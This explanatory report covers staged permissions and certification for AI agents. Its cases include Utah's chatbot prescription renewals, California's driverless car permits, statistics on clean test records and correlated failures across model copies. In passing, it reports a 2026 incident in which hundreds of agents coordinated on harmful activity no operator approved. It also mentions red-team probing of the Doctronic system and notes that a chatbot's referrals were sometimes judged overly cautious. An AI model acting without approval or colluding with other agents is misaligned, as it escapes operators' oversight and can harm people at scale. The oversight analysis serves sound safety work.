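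The British plan also covers who supervises. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an early product could go to hospitals and other providers that have shown enough "AI readiness". These providers would add safeguards and help gather the evidence for full authorization. A hospital without that readiness could produce a clean record simply by failing to notice mistakes. Washington State similarly requires electrical trainees to work under a certified electrician.

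Deciding which hospitals are ready will be difficult. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) record a March discussion of a scheme to accredit providers in tiers. Members had a range of views on whether it was desirable or feasible. They agreed that somebody first had to define "AI readiness" and a "novel" AI system, and they did not want early access to reduce manufacturers' responsibility for showing that their products are safe. Hospitals would also need some incentive to move up the tiers, since becoming an approved supervisor takes staff and money.

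On 6 October, the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The response sets out first steps, so no results yet show whether staged authorization protects patients or how long products will spend under supervision.

Singapore has taken a lighter approach that covers agents in any industry. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary and does not create a licence. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy, tools and access to data before deploying it, and to define when a person must approve an action. It also warns that people may trust an agent too readily after it has worked well for a while.

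A refund manager could use that advice without waiting for a regulator. But Weber and Taneja describe the framework as high-level, and the manager would still have to decide what record an agent needs to pass one of those checkpoints without approval.

### Objections to fixed tiers

Engin and Hand argue that fixed categories suit AI badly, because an agent's role can change while its label stays the same. The same model may summarise an article and then help with a decision about a patient. In their example of an emergency dispatch system, people decide at first and responsibility is clear. As the city relies on it more, the system does more in real time and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers, but a fixed category may not reflect these changes.

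They would instead track an agent on three continuous scales: decision authority (who actually makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without supervision), and accountability (who answers for the outcome). A single number for "level of autonomy" would blur the difference between the first two. A fraud detector, for example, may run all day without supervision but only flag payments for a person to review. If it starts declining payments itself, its process autonomy is unchanged, but it has much more decision authority and needs stronger safeguards.

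Engin and Hand would keep categories. They compare their approach to body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight, with cutoffs at 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese". One of their thresholds for AI is the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. The refund shop reaches this threshold when the agent handles more than 160 claims a day, the most one clerk can check.

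A manager could accept much of this and still want tiers. A refund either goes out or waits for the clerk, so a continuous score eventually has to become a yes or a no. Separate tiers for each skill also answer part of the objection, since the agent can have more freedom with lost parcels than with damaged coats. Engin and Hand themselves warn that rules that change too quickly cause confusion.

Measurement may be the bigger difficulty. Engin and Hand acknowledge that researchers still need standard ways to place a system on the scales. One measure they suggest for hospitals is how often clinicians override the AI, because a fall could mean that authority is shifting to the machine. Weber and Taneja's correction rate is nearly the same measure, but they treat a low rate as a reason to give the agent more freedom, while Engin and Hand treat it as a warning that the agent may already have too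 much. Either interpretation could be right in a given case, and the manager would need an independent check, such as planted errors, to find out which.

Adjustable thresholds could also make it easier to relax the rules for bad reasons. Engin and Hand cite lenders, who may loosen their standards when the economy is growing and tighten them when it shrinks. A shop manager would be most tempted to loosen the threshold before Christmas, when the clerk has the least time to notice the consequences. A fixed tier is less precise, but the manager would have to break a written rule to get around it.

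Another alternative is to decide action by action. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that software check, just before each consequential action, whether the evidence behind the agent's permission still applies. The owner first sets a limit on what the agent may ever do. Within that limit, the software tracks the evidence for the agent's reliability and the conditions under which it holds, and reassesses what the agent may do when those conditions change.

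Suppose a trading agent's tests assumed a fairly calm market, and prices suddenly collapse. Its good test results no longer apply, even though the agent hasn't changed. The software that controls its permissions might cut its trading limit, require a person's approval or let it only make recommendations. Each change in permission gets a new version number. If the agent queued an order under version 41 and its limit fell in version 42, the software rejects the order before it reaches the market.

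Tiers handle changes this fast poorly. Suppose the refund agent did well in tests with access to a database of known fraudsters. If the database goes offline, the software could immediately send every claim above $50 to the clerk, but with a tier that the manager reviews monthly, the agent might go on paying claims of up to $200 for weeks without the information it needs.

Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading scenarios. The tests showed that the software could reduce and restore permissions and reject outdated orders, but not that it prevents harm in real use. The system also depends on people listing the relevant conditions beforehand. If fraudsters invent a new kind of forged receipt and nobody has told the software to look for it, the agent's permission will not change. Shajari accepts that writing a requirement into the system does not guarantee protection if the software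 cannot reliably observe or enforce it.

Even if every action is checked, somebody still has to set the agent's ceiling and decide when to raise it. Hospitals already combine a committee's lasting permission with a supervisor's judgement of each case. Similarly, the manager could raise the refund agent's limit to $200 based on its record, while the software still sends a $150 claim to the clerk because the customer opened the account yesterday.

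## Staged permits already given to AI: prescription renewals and driverless cars

Most of the tiers described so far have not been put into practice, but Utah and California have each given AI systems permission in stages, with real people at risk. A chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah, and driverless taxis carry passengers in California. Like the refund manager, officials in both states had to decide what record was good enough for the next stage, and at first neither state set a pass mark.

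### How Utah lets a chatbot renew prescriptions

Doctronic is an American company whose AI system asks people about their health online. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorize a prescription, so the company applied to the state's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which officials temporarily waive a rule for one company. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026.

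Under the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to act against the system for unlicensed prescribing as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, and the office can end the arrangement at any time for any reason. The agreement is not strictly a licence, but Eric Bressman, one of the researchers who proposed licensing medical AI, says in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that something non-human now has a medical licence, whatever people call it.

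The system may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it, but it may not start a new medicine or change a dose. Renewals are limited to a fixed list of 192 entries, mostly common drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people misuse them.

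A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescription records, and refers the patient to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects they have noticed, what else they take, and whether their health has changed. It recommends a renewal if the answers fit medical guidelines and otherwise passes the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

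Physician review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The move to phase two is the more important promotion, because from then on a patient may already have taken the pills when a physician reads the case. The full review in the agreement still appears to be the plan for that phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), an April letter to the state's medical board, still described phase two as clinician review soon after the prescription goes out, and kept random sampling for phase three. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program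 in Utah* both describe a much lighter phase two, with a check on 10% of cases.

But the state has changed how Doctronic reaches phase two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval.

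Requiring 250 reviewed renewals for each drug group is a clear improvement. Under the old rule, 250 renewals, mostly for blood pressure pills and allergy sprays, could have let the system renew blood thinners without prior review. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, Doctronic needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions to advance all of them, and the blood-thinner class, with only five drugs, could stay in phase one for a long time.

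In July 2026, ABC News reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one, with physicians checking every case. The first term ran until October 2026, and the pilot can continue after that only if the office extends it.

### Benchmarks without pass marks

The office will have 250 cases as evidence when it considers a promotion, but it also needs a standard for judging them. Even a perfect record over that many cases can rule out only fairly common errors.

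The agreement lists three benchmarks for phase one: the share of eligible requests the system approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy successfully. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement gives no required figure for any benchmark. The office could advance the system to the next phase with 85% physician agreement or refuse to with 98%, and an outsider could not tell whether it set its standard before or after seeing the results.

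Some of the benchmarks are also poor measures of safety. A system that approved every request, including unsafe ones, would have a perfect approval rate and would probably please patients.

The agreement also doesn't require an examination with known answers, which dog teams, electricians and doctors all have to pass. Doctronic's proposal instead cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which Doctronic's two founders co-wrote. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas the pilot is about whether someone who has taken a drug for years should stay on it.

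For a better test, physicians could write several hundred renewal requests, some with a hidden reason to refuse, such as a new pregnancy or a recent change in kidney function, and count how many of those reasons the system finds. The test would also need plenty of safe requests to measure false alarms, just as a dog's test needs blank rooms.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and judged the other 31% overly cautious.

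Out of every 100 requests, about 66 ended in a renewal that the first physician accepted, and in six the physician wanted more information. Another 19 were sensible referrals, and nine were referrals the physician thought unnecessary. A cautious system is a reasonable place to start, because a wrong renewal can hurt someone.

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the system recommended about 180 renewals. A 91% agreement rate in 180 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 94%.

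Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, which counts the renewals that at least one physician found appropriate. A second physician reviewed the case when the first asked for more information. These second opinions are useful because competent physicians often disagree about how much they need to know. But rechecking just the objections can only raise the score. If a second physician had also reviewed the renewals that the first accepted, some would probably have drawn objections too.

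The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, gives a more informative comparison. It reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If that holds up, much of the 9% may reflect ordinary differences between physicians.

Agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the company seeking promotion also supplied its graders. They also judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about fainting, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the physician and the system could agree and both be wrong. Hospital supervisors have the same problem when a resident's notes are incomplete, but they can ask the patient directly.

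The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine specialists, makes a similar objection in a letter about the pilot. It argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently across real patient populations.

The evidence from outside the company is thin. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. According to the update, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases where its system and physicians disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team had tried to make the system misbehave and found potential weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

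The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could show whether physicians with no tie to Doctronic give similar answers. Until its results are available, the percentages are based on the judgments of the company's own reviewers. The office also had no robust evidence that patients benefit, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. It may therefore have to decide on the first promotion without knowing whether more people keep taking their medicines.

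Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more of the cases it now refers. This would make the service more useful but change the system whose decisions the physicians had checked. The office said it welcomed the caution in a new system and was not rushing to reduce it.

### The medical board asks Utah to stop

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued on medical grounds that each renewal is a clinical decision, a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or find that the drug no longer works. A patient who keeps renewing without such a review may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

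The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the ordinary standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks.

The state's main reason is a good response to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens when physicians stop reviewing renewals beforehand, which the pilot is meant to bring about. The promise to act on missed benchmarks is also hard to assess because the agreement doesn't define what counts as missing one.

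The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made the state's case more fully two weeks later in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office argued that critics were comparing the system with an ideal physician who studies the full chart, while real renewals are often much more hurried. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Most states, including Utah, also let pharmacists give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record alone.

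Refusing a permit can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, and another that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A chatbot might help some of these people, though difficulty renewing prescriptions causes only part of the problem.

The office acknowledged that its comparison had limits. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, but the chatbot has only a text conversation and a record of dispensed drugs. A full medical record also helps most with long-term illness, because the right dose may depend on how the patient's kidneys or blood pressure have changed. The office still recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, reasoning that a strict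 requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot was meant to help.

The criticism did lead to tighter limits on particular drugs. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about several, and the memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For three blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit after about 90 days, and current lab results on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

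In its memorandum, the office defends the drug list partly because it excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring, yet it also proposes lab tests for several medicines on the list. The earlier expert review had apparently missed some risks that the boards recognised. The state later confirmed that it had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from the list.

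### What changed in the newer pilots

In October 2026, Utah added three pilots. They cover initial prescriptions for acne, more prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually run without human review.

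The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the system diagnoses the patient and chooses the treatment, so its scope is small. The company, Nolla Health, may treat only adults with milder acne, and only with low-risk creams and gels. The system must block or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and it may not prescribe isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug taken as a pill.

For the pilots that diagnose and treat, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes much firmer rules for promotion:

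1. **Before release.** Two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. **Weekly review afterwards.** A company can apply for this stage only if physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and the system has never missed a hard stop, such as a pregnancy.
3. **Sampling.** Physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month and immediately review any reported harm or clinical disagreement.

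These rules address several weaknesses in the first agreement. They add a pass mark, and a system that misses it is not promoted. The rule on hard stops also separates dangerous errors from the rest, so a system could agree with physicians 99% of the time and still fail because it prescribed to one pregnant patient.

Demotion no longer depends entirely on an official's judgement either. If a severe adverse event or critical failure occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review. The office also plans to have outside auditors examine decision logs and test the safeguards.

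If the 95% rule applied to Doctronic's renewals, the result would depend on how agreement was defined. The system would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted (91% agreement) but pass if a second physician could overrule an objection (97%). A pass mark is therefore of limited use unless the rules also specify whose agreement counts and what happens when two reviewers differ.

The state is considering similar stages for the long term. In one model from its slides for the medical board, federal regulators would evaluate an AI system's training, and the state would then monitor the system during a "digital residency". When the state prepared the slides, about 40 more proposals were waiting for review, so the office will need either many more clinicians or rules that take less judgement to apply.

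### California's permits for driverless cars

California's staged permits for driverless cars have a longer record, and the evidence is easier to check because a car crash is harder to overlook than a poor prescription. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit. The first lets a company test its cars with a trained safety driver who can take over. The second allows tests with nobody at the wheel, as long as the company can communicate with the car remotely. The third, for deployment, lets the company make its cars available to the public. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

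Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, both advanced through these permit stages. The rules at the time set no minimum mileage for any stage. Each company certified that it had tested its cars under suitable conditions and was satisfied that they were safe, and gave the DMV a summary of its testing.

In April 2025, the DMV proposed requiring companies to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before testing without one, and another 50,000 miles before deployment. An average American driver takes about four years to cover 50,000 miles, but a fleet of 100 cars could do it in less than a week, at 500 miles each. Miles also have the same weakness as an apprentice's hours, since 50,000 miles on quiet suburban roads would be poor preparation for central San Francisco.

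California also limited early work. In September 2021, the DMV let Cruise offer driverless rides to the public only in parts of San Francisco, at up to 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Teenagers with new licences are limited to nearly the opposite hours. Software doesn't get tired at night, and empty streets make its task easier.

### Waymo's safety record

In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. Their data cover 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports. For the human rates, they used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, counted only similar roads and vehicles, and adjusted for minor injuries not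 reported to the police. They counted crashes regardless of fault.

Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing death or suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

The researchers work for Waymo, and the comparison depends on their adjustments, but differences this large would be hard to explain by adjustments alone. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the insurer's data on human drivers would predict. Claims data come from claimants and insurers, so they depend less on what a company chooses to report.

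The results apply only to the streets where Waymo drove, and they compare its cars with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or exhausted. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths.

Nearly all of this evidence also came after Waymo had permission to drive without a human. Injuries are too rare for a few thousand miles of testing to show such a difference in advance. California had to approve Waymo on weaker evidence, and it became clear only later that the decision had been a good one.

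### How Cruise lost its permits

The same staged process went badly with Cruise. On 10 August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and the company agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over is usually sensible. A human driver would almost certainly have known a person was under the car.

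The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, less than eleven weeks after the company's biggest promotion. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the officials learned about the dragging from another government agency.

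Cruise at first insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to do so, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that they had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the DMV had moved it from the last permit stage back to the first. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

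### Who measures, and who reports the failure

In both states, the company produced most of the evidence for moving to the next stage, but California's regulators can check that evidence more easily. People outside Waymo, including police officers, insurers, hospitals and passers-by, notice a crash. A bad prescription renewal may cause a fall or a bleed weeks later, and the patient and the emergency doctor may not realize that a chatbot was involved. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety in Utah than in California.

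The two states have also scaled back permissions for different reasons. Utah removed two drugs from its list after specialists pointed out risks, without waiting for a patient to be harmed. California acted against Cruise after a serious injury and a breakdown of trust. It is better to act on expert criticism when that works, but nobody predicted that a car would drag a pedestrian while trying to park safely, so regulators also need a way to respond to surprises.

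Utah's new 24-hour rule relies on the company to make the report. Cruise had strong reasons to be open with the DMV and still left out the most important fact. Utah could depend less on companies by contacting a random sample of patients a month after their renewals, or by comparing the renewals with hospital records. The refund manager is better placed than either state because she can check the shop's own payment records without asking the agent's supplier what went wrong.

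## Copies: how much evidence one certificate needs when it covers many agents

Utah will consider giving its prescription chatbot more freedom with a group of medicines after physicians have reviewed 250 of its prescriptions in that group. Even if all 250 were perfect, the system could still be making a serious mistake in 1 in 84 cases. At that rate, a doctor handling 5,000 renewals would make about 60 serious mistakes, while software handling a million would make about 12,000.

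### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the refund agent gets each claim wrong with probability *p*, regardless of how it did on the others. The chance that it gets *n* claims right in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time will get ten claims right in a row about 60% of the time, so such a run is weak evidence against a 5% error rate.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the exact solution:

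(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So *np* ≈ 3, and

***p* ≈ 3/*n*.**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The statistician James Hanley explained it to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* argues that every practising surgeon should know it, because a surgeon who has had no complications so far can easily conclude that an operation is safe.

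| Clean cases | 95% upper bound | Failures at that rate in 5,000 cases | Failures at that rate in 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | About 1,300 | About 259,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 60 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 100 |

A person who decides 20 cases a day decides about 5,000 a year, so a record of 1,000 clean cases is consistent with up to about 15 failures a year. For an agent that decides a million cases a year, the same record is consistent with up to about 3,000 failures.

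The upper bound on an agent's failure rate is different from the chance that its next run fails. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, point out that if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next run fails after ten clean ones is 1 in 12, or about 8%, compared with an upper bound of 25.9%. By the same method, an agent with 1,000 clean cases would have about a 0.1% chance of failing the next one, a third of the upper bound.

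This matters when the manager compares the agent with an alternative. If the clerk is known to get 0.2% of claims wrong, the agent looks worse than the clerk when judged by its upper bound (0.3%) but better when judged by its best estimate (0.1%). Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who use the upper bound to be cautious can make worse decisions. The bound is more useful for judging how high the error rate could be, which is the main worry when one certificate covers a million cases.

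### From tolerable harm to the size of the test

The manager can also work backwards from the harm that the whole deployment may cause. If the certificate will cover *M* cases and the owner can bear *F* failures, the failure rate must stay below *F*/*M*, so the test needs about

***n* = 3*M*/*F***

clean cases. Suppose a supplier sells the refund agent to many shops, where it will decide a million claims a year. Each false payment costs at most $50, and the supplier can bear losses of $5,000, or 100 false payments. The test then needs 30,000 clean cases. For a clerk who decides 5,000 claims, 150 would do.

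If the supplier raises the limit to $200 per refund, the same $5,000 covers only 25 false payments, and the test needs 120,000 clean cases. A low limit on early work therefore reduces both the number of clean cases needed and the losses.

For very serious errors, the formula requires an impractical number of tests. To keep the expected number of failures below one, *n* must be three times *M*, or three million clean test cases before a million real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials can rule out a harm rate of 1%, and many existing safety tests for AI models are large enough to do this. For rare and catastrophic harms, she finds the tests about a thousand times too small. A certificate for an agent that could cause such harm must rest partly on other evidence, such as a technical barrier that makes the harmful action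 impossible.

Taneja and Weber apply the bound to agents that run commands on a company's computers. They propose requiring 29 clean approvals in a row for low-risk work such as editing documentation, where the owner might tolerate a 10% failure rate. For changes to business logic, where the owner might tolerate only 2%, they propose 149. A person would always have to approve thirteen kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to access rights.

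After a rejection, the count goes back to zero. An agent that fails exactly 2% of the time would need 965 reviews, on average, to get 149 approvals in a row. Taneja and Weber treat this as the amount of human attention the rule requires, but repeated chances also let an agent pass by luck, as they do with correction rates. At 1,000 claims a day, this agent would pass in about a day. The 95% guarantee holds only if the manager fixes the length of the test beforehand.

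A small failure rate also adds up over many actions. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% chance of failing on each action has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that for dangerous tasks with several steps, a clean test is evidence about single attempts, while the risk in use comes from a long series of them. The chance of cheating an agent also grows with repeated attempts. If each false claim has an independent 1% chance of success, a fraudster who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

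### When every copy has the same flaw

So far, only the number of cases has mattered. But a thousand copies of one agent carry a different kind of risk from a thousand clerks, even if each group decides a million claims.

Suppose each of 1,000 workers has a 1% chance of having some flaw, such as accepting receipts with an altered date. If each worker's chance is independent of the others', about ten will have the flaw. The number typically differs from ten by about three (the standard deviation), so it will almost never exceed 20. If the workers are all copies of one agent, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

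If each flawed worker costs the company $1,000, independent workers will cost it about $10,000, which it can plan for. The copies will probably cost it nothing, but there is a 1% chance that they will cost it $1 million, which even a company that could easily pay $10,000 every year might not survive.

There are cases in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two workers (0 if their flaws are unrelated, 1 if they always share them), the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

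*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With 1,000 workers, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 32, so shared flaws can dominate the risk even when workers aren't identical.

Testing helps, but it can miss the flaw. If the flaw causes an error in one claim out of 1,000, a test with 1,000 claims will miss it 37% of the time. Among independent workers, about four of the ten flawed ones would pass, but copies share one test result, so either all of them would pass or none would.

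Shared failures have already happened outside tests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. In a group of that many people, more would probably have objected.

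Copies of a language model can give different answers because the software normally picks each word partly at random, but their errors can still be closely correlated. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) asked small models questions based on common misconceptions and found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. At about that level, ten copies provide only as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and so do 1,000. The questions may have exaggerated the effect, since models probably learn the same misconceptions from the same texts, but a shop that asks five copies of its agent to check one another still probably won't get five independent opinions.

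### How often different models make the same mistake

A shop could use models from different companies instead, but their mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

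Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated financial markets, where two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be common to all of them.

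In a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

People also share misconceptions, so models' shared errors should be compared with those of a group of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, while he estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time on the main set of questions. The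 gap is larger in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three leading companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether these figures show a special problem with AI, since two models can fail together simply because a question is hard. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the extra correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a flaw, the questions it affects will look hard, and the method will hide the correlation the flaw causes. They found signs of this too, and conclude that the data can't settle whether hard questions or shared flaws explain the correlation.

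If every available model misreads a certain kind of receipt, the shop pays the false claims whether the receipts are hard to read or the models share a flaw. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because a clerk may easily read receipts that all the models misread. These studies tested answers to set questions, mostly from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so they don't show how often whole agents fail together at work.

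### What copies make easier

Copying also has a large advantage, because every copy's experience is evidence about all the others. Suppose a flaw causes one bad refund in 100,000. A clerk who decides 5,000 claims a year would see it about once in 20 years, and would probably put it down to bad luck. Copies that together decide a million claims a year would see it about ten times a year, the first time after about five weeks. A thousand clerks would each need retraining to fix such a flaw. The supplier can correct every copy at once, though a bad correction would also reach them all.

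Copies also require fewer test cases. To show that each of 1,000 clerks has a failure rate below 0.3%, an examiner would need 1,000 clean cases from every clerk, a million in total. For 1,000 copies of one agent, 1,000 clean cases give the same bound for all of them. If the supplier tested a million cases anyway and found no failures, the bound would fall to three in a million. Copying therefore makes it practical to collect very strong evidence. The danger is that an examiner will test the agent only as much as a single clerk, even though its copies will do the work of 1,000.

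Pooling evidence from different copies is valid only if the copies run in the same configuration, so shops that give the agent different instructions can't simply combine their records.

The test cases must also be similar to the ones the copies will handle, and they should be largely independent, because 1,000 claims from a single fraud ring may provide little more evidence than one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for test cases that differ from real ones in a known way, but no formula can make up for leaving a kind of claim out of the test.

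Honest reporting may be the hardest condition to meet. If people notice and report only a share *d* of failures, a record of *n* cases with no reported failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(*dn*). When the clerk catches 40% of errors, 1,000 claims with no reported errors give a bound of 0.75%, not 0.3%. If only one failure in 100 is reported, a million claims provide no more evidence than 10,000 properly checked ones. Customers complain when a shop refuses a good claim, so the unreported failures are more likely to be payments to fraudsters, who have no reason to report them.

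Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under regulatory guidance, companies should not use voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. If a side effect never appeared in the trials, they should use the rule of three to estimate how common it could be. A supplier could likewise use complaints to discover new kinds of failure, but it would need random checks to estimate the failure rate.

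Pooled records can also help estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear. A method from the 1950s, originally for counting animal species, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 20,000 claims revealed nine kinds of error and four of them appeared only once, the chance that the next claim shows a new kind is about 4 in 20,000, or 0.02%. At a million claims a year, that is a starting rate of about 200 such claims a year.

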